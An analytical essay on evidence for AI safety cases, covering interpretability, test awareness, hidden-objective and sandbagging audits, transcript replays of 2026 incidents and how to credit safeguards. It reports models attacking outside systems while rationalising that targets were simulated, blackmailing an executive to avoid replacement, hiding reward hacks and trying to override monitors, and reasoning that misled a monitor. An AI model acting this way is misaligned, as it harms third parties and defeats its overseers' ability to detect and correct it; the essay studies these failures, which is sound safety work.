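If a company had recorded 40 incidents, and 6 of them were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident would be of a new kind would be about 15%. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of estimate, but near misses may not be. After Three Mile Island, Joseph Minarick and Christine Kukielka reviewed about 19,400 reports of events at American reactors between 1969 and 1979 and identified 169 as precursors, events that could have led to severe core damage if more had gone wrong. From these they estimated in 1982 that each reactor had between a 1 in 600 and a 1 in 220 chance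 of such damage per year, at least thirty times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for a melted core. The nuclear industry's own institute thought their estimate was about thirty times too high. Their method still included sequences of events that nobody had drawn beforehand, although they needed event trees to judge how close each one had come to severe core damage.

AI companies could keep similar records. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, found the four cases again and found no others of similar or worse severity. The reactor analysts had far fewer records. But Anthropic's search first looked for signs of internet access, so it is mainly evidence about whether a known kind of incident happened again. To estimate how often new kinds occur, a company would have to record anything its staff could not explain, whether or not it resembled an earlier case.

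A developer can also try to limit many unlisted routes at once by finding something they all require. Claim 1 in the August report serves this purpose for every route that requires a model to hide its actions, but it offers no protection on the others. In the summer's incidents, the models reached other people's systems even though their actions were visible in the transcripts.

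## Evidence about causes inside the model

Many unlisted routes to harm require a model disposed to take them. Good behaviour in tests can't by itself show that a model lacks this disposition, because the same behaviour can have several causes.

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which they could attack people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but apparently for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while that of Opus 5.5 was mostly about harm and the limits of the task, which is more reassuring. However, the newer Claude models also suspected that the exercise was a test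 of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising tests.

Running more tests may not show whether something is wrong with a model. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96% of tests and takes the rest to be real, it will misbehave in 2% of all tests and have about a 13% chance of passing 100 independent ones. If it recognises 99.9%, its chance of passing all 100 is about 95%, and its results will look almost the same as those of a model with nothing wrong.

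Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. That was in April, and later models may be better at telling the two apart. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs in AISI's later exercises, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. Testers can also look for the cause of the behaviour inside the model.

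### Misalignment as a property of a computation

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report defines misalignment by what happens inside the model. In the definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, misalignment is a "latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

- A reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave.
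- It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it. If a model schemes within a single forward pass (one run through the network, which produces the next word or part of a word), the computation is misaligned even if the output looks harmless.

Suppose a model reviews a software change and approves it, and the change is safe. The model may have checked the code and found no fault. Or it may have noticed that someone was monitoring it and decided this was a bad time to let a flaw through. The output is the same in both cases, but only the second computation is misaligned.

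To apply the definition directly, a developer must know what the model computed and whether that computation could affect what the model does. Finding a suspicious pattern inside the model gives evidence only about what it computed. To test whether the pattern affects the output, someone has to change the pattern and see whether the output changes. The result applies only to the contexts studied, so a claim about the whole model also needs an argument that those contexts are representative of the others. Anthropic acknowledges in the definition that the tools for a full understanding may not exist yet.

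Mowshowitz likes the definition but would require that the reasonable person find the computation unjustified on reflection, since a model may sometimes have good reason to break a rule. This change would make the definition fairer but harder to apply, because an investigator would also have to judge the model's reasons.

In its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic accepted that good behaviour would be insufficient evidence of alignment if a model did nothing wrong for months after release to avoid discovery. It considered this very unlikely because it expected that earlier models would have failed more visibly first. It also cited its attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, in which small changes to its normal training had not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. A model with a deliberately planted objective readily disclosed it until researchers trained it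 intensively not to. Most of those experiments used models weaker than Opus 4.6, so they provide less reassurance about later models.

### Reading and altering internal activity

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent, and sometimes change them to see how this affects the model's behaviour.

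Anthropic used two tools to interpret Mythos 5's activations from the most serious of the four incidents it disclosed in the summer of 2026. The model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of description. At 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. The other tool measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually precede a given word. It detected words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

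These readings suggest that the model had unstated doubts. Anthropic considers them weak evidence, partly because the autoencoder can produce false readings. The 19% is also hard to interpret without a control. If the tool gave the same "real" reading at 19% of actions in a simulated environment, the result would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

Anthropic did make a comparison for another model, an unreleased research model that broke into outside systems. In 210 answers, that model wrote that it would not attack real targets but then carried on with its task. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of them. Anthropic found no such sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This may be weak evidence, because only 15 other answers to the same question said the model would not attack real targets. If the comparison used only those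 15, the chance of finding no sign in any of them would be 48%, even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups.

Altering a representation tests more directly whether it causes behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained an open model with 49 billion parameters to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often during tests than in ordinary use. This harmless habit gave them a known difference between the model's behaviour in tests and elsewhere. They then added a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the model's activations to push it away from representing its situation as a test. The model then wrote code much as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had built the vector from the model as it was before they taught it the habit,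 so the method did not depend on knowing the habit in advance.

Anthropic tried something similar on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model had remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, although it still behaved no worse than its predecessors. Recognising tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes the same kind of experiment and measurements of unspoken test awareness.

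Altering a representation inside a model can greatly change how often the model behaves harmfully. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues gave an early version of Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Strengthening a representation associated with desperation raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening one associated with calm lowered it to zero.

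Such experiments need a control, because any large change to the activations can disrupt a model. Suppose that suppressing test awareness raises the rate of misbehaviour from 1% to 5%, but a random change of the same strength raises it to 4%. Most of the increase would then come from the disruption, and at most one percentage point could be due to the model no longer recognising the test.

### Looking for a planted objective

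Nobody knows what a perfect investigation of an ordinary model would find. Researchers can get around this by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did so in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to write whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model had read documents describing 52 invented biases of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It even exploited some biases that it had never been rewarded for exploiting in training, which suggested that it had learned a general objective rather than a set of separate habits.

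Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within three days. They used interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The exercise shows that outsiders can find a hidden objective in a language model, but it provides less evidence about why one team failed while the others succeeded. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the biases. An investigator who suspects that a model is naturally misaligned may find no document that describes the problem.

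To test auditing tools on more models, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) later built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. They measured how often an AI investigator found the behaviour with different tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated varied prompts and analysed the replies. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the investigator, because it can fail to recognise the relevant evidence a tool produces.

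Models that deliberately underperform have been harder to identify. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues at AISI, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify the ones that did. The second team could not do so reliably. Behavioural tests failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising, but the researchers identified ways to defeat those too.

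A positive finding from inside a model can be backed up by the model's behaviour. For example, an auditor who suspects from the activations that a model favours chocolate can ask it for a roast fish recipe. If the model adds chocolate, anyone can see the evidence. A negative finding can't be confirmed this way, because it doesn't suggest a particular prompt to try.

### When a search finds nothing

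How much a clean audit should reassure a developer depends on the audit's detection rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2.7% if the audit finds 75% of hidden objectives, but only to about 8.2% if it finds 20%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting objectives in models and testing whether the audit finds them, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of objectives they know how to plant.

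Even tools with high detection rates miss some cases. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a simple classifier to recognise deception from the activations of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the classifier caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. If a model gave ten deceptive answers among a million, the classifier would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. The 95–99% also applies only to the forms of deception the researchers tested, and a new form might produce different activations.

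Interpretability methods can also miss a dangerous computation. Many of them break activations into features that people can label, but the features leave part of the activity unexplained, and the computation could be in that part. It could also use features whose labels seem harmless, or occur only in contexts that the researchers don't examine. These gaps are especially important under Anthropic's definition, because it concerns one computation in one context.

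In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. Shortly afterwards, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour looked likely to detect deceptive AI with high reliability using current methods. Researchers can't measure all the errors in their tools or establish that they have found everything important, and an advanced model might learn to evade the tools. He still wanted developers to use interpretability as one defence among several, since it can catch problems that other methods miss. In December 2025, he and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and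 towards problems where they could measure whether a method helped.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He pointed to progress on networks trained with most of their connections set to zero. For simple tasks, researchers can isolate a small circuit in such a network and check that it still does the task when they disable everything else. This is a stronger test of an explanation than attaching a plausible label to a feature. But these networks are much less capable than commercial models, and the circuits cover only narrow tasks. Gao gives a good reason to continue the research, but he does not answer Nanda's doubts about whether a developer can rely on a clean result today.

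A safety case can use a positive finding more confidently than a negative one. If a model misbehaves three times as often when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, the developer has good reason to distrust the model's earlier test results. If the rate of misbehaviour doesn't change, the model may behave well for reasons unrelated to being tested, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong representation.

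### Testing the simulation explanation

In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, a causal claim that investigators could test. AISI was more cautious about its own incident that summer, in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

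The evidence for Anthropic's explanation looks strong at first. When Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of the harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, its reasoning treated the systems as real but described the people it met as bots or actors.

This pattern has two possible explanations. The model may have attacked because it believed nothing was real, or its drive to finish the task may have produced both the attack and the reasoning that excused it. If the belief causes the attacks, giving the model evidence that the target is real should reduce them. If the drive to finish causes both, the attacks should continue, with or without a new excuse.

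Anthropic and AISI each tested this by replaying transcripts. They took the record of an incident up to a chosen point, edited it and let the model continue. A second model simulated the results of the first model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. Adding technical signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its exercise stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the model wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". When Anthropic instead added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original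 route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

AISI replayed an incident of its own, in which Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a public software project. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

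| Model and incident | Change to the transcript | Replays in which the conduct continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, PyPI upload | None | About 45% |
| | Technical signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| | A line stating that the host is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Mythos 5, AISI's incident | 16 pieces of information about the maintainer | 100% |
| | The same, plus "DO NOT ATTACK" | 12% |
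| Research model, outside systems | None | 94.5% |
| | An inserted thought that the environment is real | 0% |
| | An inserted thought that it is simulated | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, real company | None | 69% |
| | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | A banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

The rates for different incidents are not directly comparable, because the investigators counted different actions. The figures for Opus 4.7, for example, include even reading public pages. Within each incident, however, the changes show what affected the model's behaviour. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so more evidence of that made no difference. It had assumed it had permission, and it mostly stopped when the transcript contradicted that assumption. The research model stopped reliably only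 when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning the conclusion that the environment was real. The belief that the environment was simulated therefore explains Opus 4.7's behaviour poorly, the research model's better and Mythos 5's only partly.

One line stopped Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, but 16 edits did not stop its attack on the maintainer. The position of the information may explain some of the difference. In another set of replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. AISI's edits were in a summary of past work, and its replays ran for up to 50 turns, so the model had many chances to return to its plan. Järviniemi and colleagues note that instructions about scope would more often appear in the prompt than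 in a summary. The two incidents also involved different attacks, so position may not be the whole explanation.

Other evidence suggests that the model's stated belief followed its plan. Anthropic paused the PyPI transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to upload the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although it had seen more evidence that the internet was real. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment at only 1% of its actions.

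AISI found a similar bias in the model's arguments. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though a human who programs with AI tools would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, and every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

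Both teams conclude that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts after the event, into concluding that nothing in the PyPI incident was real. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it.

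The replays also have limits. They begin from transcripts in which the model is already committed to a plan or close to it, so they are better evidence of why it continues than of why it starts. They also take place in simulations, so a model that calls its target fake during a replay is right even if its reasoning is poor. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of its study because it recognised the simulation too often. Finally, an edit changes the evidence the model sees, and affects its internal representations only indirectly. Anthropic read the activations from the incidents but did not report altering them. An experiment that suppressed the representation of a simulation and then counted attacks would test the explanation more directly.

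A case from medicine shows the risk of relying on a plausible mechanism without such a count. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives, and enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already reduced. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, died, more than twice the rate among patients on placebo (26 of 743).

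## Choosing safeguards and crediting them

The heart drugs suppressed irregular beats, and doctors wrongly credited them with saving lives because those beats seemed to lead to death. AI developers can make a similar mistake with safeguards. A filter may stop nearly every request its designers had in mind and still do little to reduce the harm they were worried about.

### Safeguards before and after the event

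A developer who knows the pathway to a harm can see where to put a safeguard. If the worry is that an untrained person will use a model's advice to grow a pathogen, the developer can train the model to refuse the relevant questions, filter its answers, and test whether the filter works. The claim that "the model does not contribute to mass casualties" doesn't specify which questions to refuse, so a developer who starts from it will look for measures that help however the harm arises, such as limiting who can use the model, releasing it in stages, and preparing to respond to and recover from incidents.

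The bow-tie diagram puts a single event in the middle. Preventive barriers sit on the left, between the causes and the event, and mitigative barriers, which limit the damage once the event has happened, sit on the right.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow tie diagram centered on the moment when people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The left side shows causes, including deceptive alignment and rapid self-improvement, and the barriers against them, including interpretability tools and limits on computing power. The right side shows the consequences, in which the agent pursues its own goals and acquires resources, and barriers that include a pre-planned incident response and an internationally coordinated shutdown.

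A bow tie around the release of a pathogen might include these safeguards:

| Safeguard | Position | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on questions about growing pathogens | Left, on one line | Routes that need those answers from the model |
| Limits on who can use the model | Left, across several lines | Every route that needs access to the model |
| Early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines | Right | Every release, including those without AI |

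A measure can work on many routes without being on the right. Anterola and colleagues represent limits on access as a multiplier applied to the harm on every pathway. Access through a public interface counts as 1 and a restricted release as less. Published weights can count as more than 1, because anyone can copy them and remove the safety features. If restricting a model to vetted users had a multiplier of 0.1 (an invented figure), the estimated $68 billion a year in added cyber harm would fall to $6.8 billion, whichever pathways the harm would have taken. Anterola and colleagues call the single multiplier a simplifying assumption. Restrictions affect some attackers more than others. For example, a gang that steals a vetted user's password loses much less access than a casual fraudster. Their evidence is also weakest on how well release conditions work.

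Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google released the model first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders. For these users, Google restricts access instead of using filters. Google also uses narrower safeguards. In *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company evaluates its protections against misuse separately for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm.

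Few safeguards work on every route to harm. Limiting customers' access does nothing to stop a model from sabotaging research inside the company that built it, and several of the pathways Anthropic lists begin with such sabotage. Incident response helps only if the harm develops slowly enough for someone to respond.

### A rule for credit

To find out how much a safeguard on one pathway reduces the risk of the outcome, an analyst can multiply three factors:

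cut in total risk = pathway's share of the risk × safeguard's effectiveness × share of blocked harm that does not move to another route

Suppose a pathway carries 60% of the risk, a safeguard stops 90% of the harm on it, and a third of the blocked harm moves elsewhere. The cut is 0.6 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.36, or 36%. If the total risk was 1% a year, it changes as follows:

| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
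| Named pathway | 0.60% | 0.06% |
| All other routes | 0.40% | 0.58% |
| Total | 1.00% | 0.64% |

A test of the safeguard would accurately show a 90% reduction for the pathway, but the reduction in the outcome would be only 36%. A perfect filter would raise that to only 40%. If the developer kept the current filter and prevented all the switching, the reduction in the outcome would be 54%.

Developers must calculate a pathway's share from the total risk, including the remainder that falls outside the named pathways. Suppose a developer calculates the 60% share from named pathways alone, and those pathways account for only half of the total risk. The pathway's true share is then 30%, so a safeguard that removes 60% of the pathway's risk should be credited with an 18% cut in total risk.

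A safeguard's stated effectiveness has to cover all of its stages together. Anthropic monitors its models' work in two stages, and the second filters out false alarms from the first. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases also discards most of the correct alarms. If the first stage caught 80% of dangerous actions and the second kept 40% of those correct alarms, the monitoring would catch 32% of dangerous actions.

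The last factor measures harm rather than the number of attackers. If half of the blocked attackers switch to another route, and each then causes two-thirds as much expected harm as before, a third of the blocked harm moves to the new route. If the new route were three times as harmful as the old one, the same switching would cause 150% as much harm as was blocked. The last factor would then be −0.5, and the safeguard would raise the total risk by 27%.

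A measure that works equally on every route has a share of 100% and leaves no other route for the harm to move to, so its credit equals its effectiveness. A general measure that reduces harm by 36% therefore gets the same credit as the 90% filter in the example. However, it may be more disruptive, because limiting access to a model also keeps many harmless users from using it, while a narrow filter affects only a few kinds of question.

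Blocking one route of attack can shift some of the harm to another, even if attackers do nothing new. In the fault tree described earlier, an attacker had a 0.2 chance of getting into a network through a software flaw and a 0.3 chance of getting in by deceiving an employee, which gave a 44% chance overall. Suppose the attacker always tries the flaw first. Out of 100 attacks, 20 succeed that way and another 24 succeed by deception. If the company fixes every flaw, the 20 attackers who would have used one try deception instead, and 6 of them succeed. Thirty per cent of the blocked break-ins therefore still happen by deception, and the overall chance falls only to 30%.

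The credits for separate safeguards can't be added together. Fixing the flaws cuts the attacker's chance by 14 percentage points, and perfect staff training would cut it by 24, but doing both would cut it by 44, to zero. The combined effect is larger than the sum when safeguards cover alternative routes, and smaller when they cover the same route. For example, two independent filters on the same route that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99%.

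### Attackers who switch

Replacing a worn valve doesn't usually make a plant more likely to fail in another way, so for accidents the last factor in the rule is often close to 1. Attackers, however, may respond to a safeguard by switching to another route. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found this pattern in international terrorism between 1968 and 1988. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

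Attackers also learn how to beat the safeguard, which lowers its effectiveness over time. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects phishing, the use of fake messages to steal information. An attacker who has failed 100 times uses those failures to improve the next attempt, so an analyst who treats each attempt as an independent trial can underestimate the risk. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 10%. If learning instead raises the chance steadily from 0.1% on the first attempt to 10% on the hundredth, the chance of at least one success is 99.5%.

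To check whether attackers would switch pathways, a developer can give testers a harmful goal and let them choose how to reach it. Testers restricted to the blocked pathway can measure only how well the block works. Testers who can choose their pathway will still miss some switching if they can use only one company's model. An attacker who moves to a competitor's model may disappear from the first company's figures without the victims being any safer.

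### A safety case based on evasion time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn a test of safeguards into an estimate of harm. The paper's hypothetical AI assistant has dangerous abilities, so the developer can't use an inability argument and has to rely on safeguards.

The case concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and uses classifiers to check what users ask and what the assistant answers. The developer also verifies users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and updates the system daily to block known jailbreaks.

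The main measurement is how long it takes to evade these safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice on the pathway would need to ask. Paid testers then try to get useful answers, and the developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant without safeguards. The results give a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion. The main test adds the delay a ban would have caused to a tester's recorded time instead of banning the tester. A separate team estimates this delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

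To link evasion time to harm, Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying and how a novice's chance of success grows with time, both without the assistant and with an unrestricted version. The safeguards make the same progress take longer, so more novices give up before they succeed.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten novices start a project each year, and anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. The project takes 40 weeks without the assistant. With the unrestricted assistant, it takes 10 weeks and requires 200 answers. The testers need an extra 15 weeks to get 200 answers past the safeguards, so the project takes 25 weeks with the safeguarded assistant.

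| Version of the assistant | Time needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 weeks | 2% | 2 |
| Without safeguards | 10 weeks | 40% | 40 |
| With safeguards | 25 weeks | 5% | 5 |

Compared with the first row, the assistant adds 38 deaths a year without safeguards and 3 with them. If the developer's limit were 5 added deaths a year, the assistant would pass only with the safeguards.

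Safeguards can also fail after release, when many more people look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because a novice still needs time to complete an attack. The developer therefore promises to keep testing during deployment and to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, restricting access if better filters don't work. This part of the case only works for harms that take a long time to cause, and they leave open the problem of threats that could cause harm within days.

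The case connects a test result to expected harm, unlike the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. But its harm model relies heavily on expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The case also measures effectiveness in much more detail than the other two factors in the credit rule. The harm model assumes that novices ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. Those who give up drop out of the calculation.

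In the example, the safeguards make 3.5 of the ten novices give up each year. If a tenth of those who gave up switched to another pathway where the assistant helped them just as much, each with the same 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, they would add 3.5 expected deaths. This would raise the assistant's contribution to 6.5, above the limit. The safety case rules this out with a separate claim that only one pathway matters, based on experts' assessment of capability tests.

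Clymer and colleagues word that claim in two ways. In their summary, the assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind except through the named pathway. In the full argument, no other pathway can raise the risk *above the limit*. The conclusion doesn't follow from the second wording. If the named pathway contributes 80% of the permitted risk and the other pathways together contribute 50%, none of them exceeds the limit alone, but the total risk is 130% of the limit.

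Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that representative requests are harder to choose when a category of harm has many routes. They suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to legitimate work. If users can't get the assistant to help with that task, they probably can't get help with the others. This inference needs evidence, because a filter may perform well on the chosen task and badly on another.

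They exclude measures that make society more resilient from their case but explain how these would fit into the formula. Such measures reduce the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does. For example, defenders could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which would also help against attackers who had switched to another company's model.

### When a pathway directs attention to the wrong place

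Once a developer has a particular pathway to harm in mind, it may narrow a broader threshold to fit it. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz accepts that a model substituting for scarce human expertise is a reasonable main scenario, but he objects that the new wording covers it "to the exclusion of other methods".

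A model could increase the danger without replacing any experts, for instance by helping a team that already has them to test ten times as many designs. A narrower threshold makes it clearer what to test and which safeguards to prepare, but a model below it could still be dangerous in another way. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to act if a model is obviously risky in the way the rules were meant to capture, even if it doesn't technically cross the threshold. That would reduce the danger, but outsiders would then be relying on the company's judgement rather than its written rule.

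Monitoring can become too narrow in the same way. Anthropic's monitors check for several kinds of misconduct, including anything that contributes to one of its eight pathways. Mowshowitz would add a category for any behaviour the monitor can't interpret. He also objects that Anthropic excludes steps in which the model uses no outside tools. A model might plan an attack or try to persuade a user during those steps. He wants Anthropic to monitor at least a small random sample of everything.

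Developers can also suppress a visible sign of a problem and leave its cause in place. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, it found these changes:

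- Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model used hacking-related terms.
- Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions reflect the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its hacks could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

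In a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It does not show that the pressure caused the 26% increase in hacking, which might have happened during training anyway. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

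Anthropic has accidentally put its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), under similar pressure. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of its models' chains of thought to the system that calculates rewards. The error affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Mowshowitz warns that a developer can also create this pressure indirectly, by letting its monitors' findings influence training decisions.

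A model can also hide a problem in response to what it reads. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. In one test, the model hacked much less when the researchers described the task as a test for reward hacking. When they told it they would check for hacking, it often tried to hide its attempts or override the monitor. A developer who judged this warning by the hacks they could see would give it too much credit.

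### When only the outcome is named

An outcome claim avoids these errors because it doesn't direct attention to any particular route or sign. For the same reason, it doesn't show which safeguard is missing. Suppose a developer promises to keep the yearly risk of a mass-casualty event below 0.1%, and an auditor finds that the developer has no filter on biological questions. The developer can reply, as it could about any missing safeguard, that its other measures keep the total low enough. To dispute this, the auditor would have to estimate the risk from unfiltered biological questions, which means building the pathway model that the promise left out.

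Naming the pathway to harm at least lets a reader see where a safeguard is missing. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic discusses the danger that a model will plant hidden weaknesses in code to help later models. It says further mitigation "should be possible" and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. Mowshowitz asks when further mitigation would be required and what the company would then do.

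If a developer names only the outcome, it may not discover that a safeguard is missing until an incident occurs. The tests behind Anthropic's incidents of summer 2026 lacked a reliable barrier between the test environment and the internet. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. None of this would have broken a promise to avoid catastrophic harm. Anthropic's eight pathways did not cover the problem either, but if the list had included "a model in a test attacks an outside system", staff would have had a specific reason to check the connection before running the tests.
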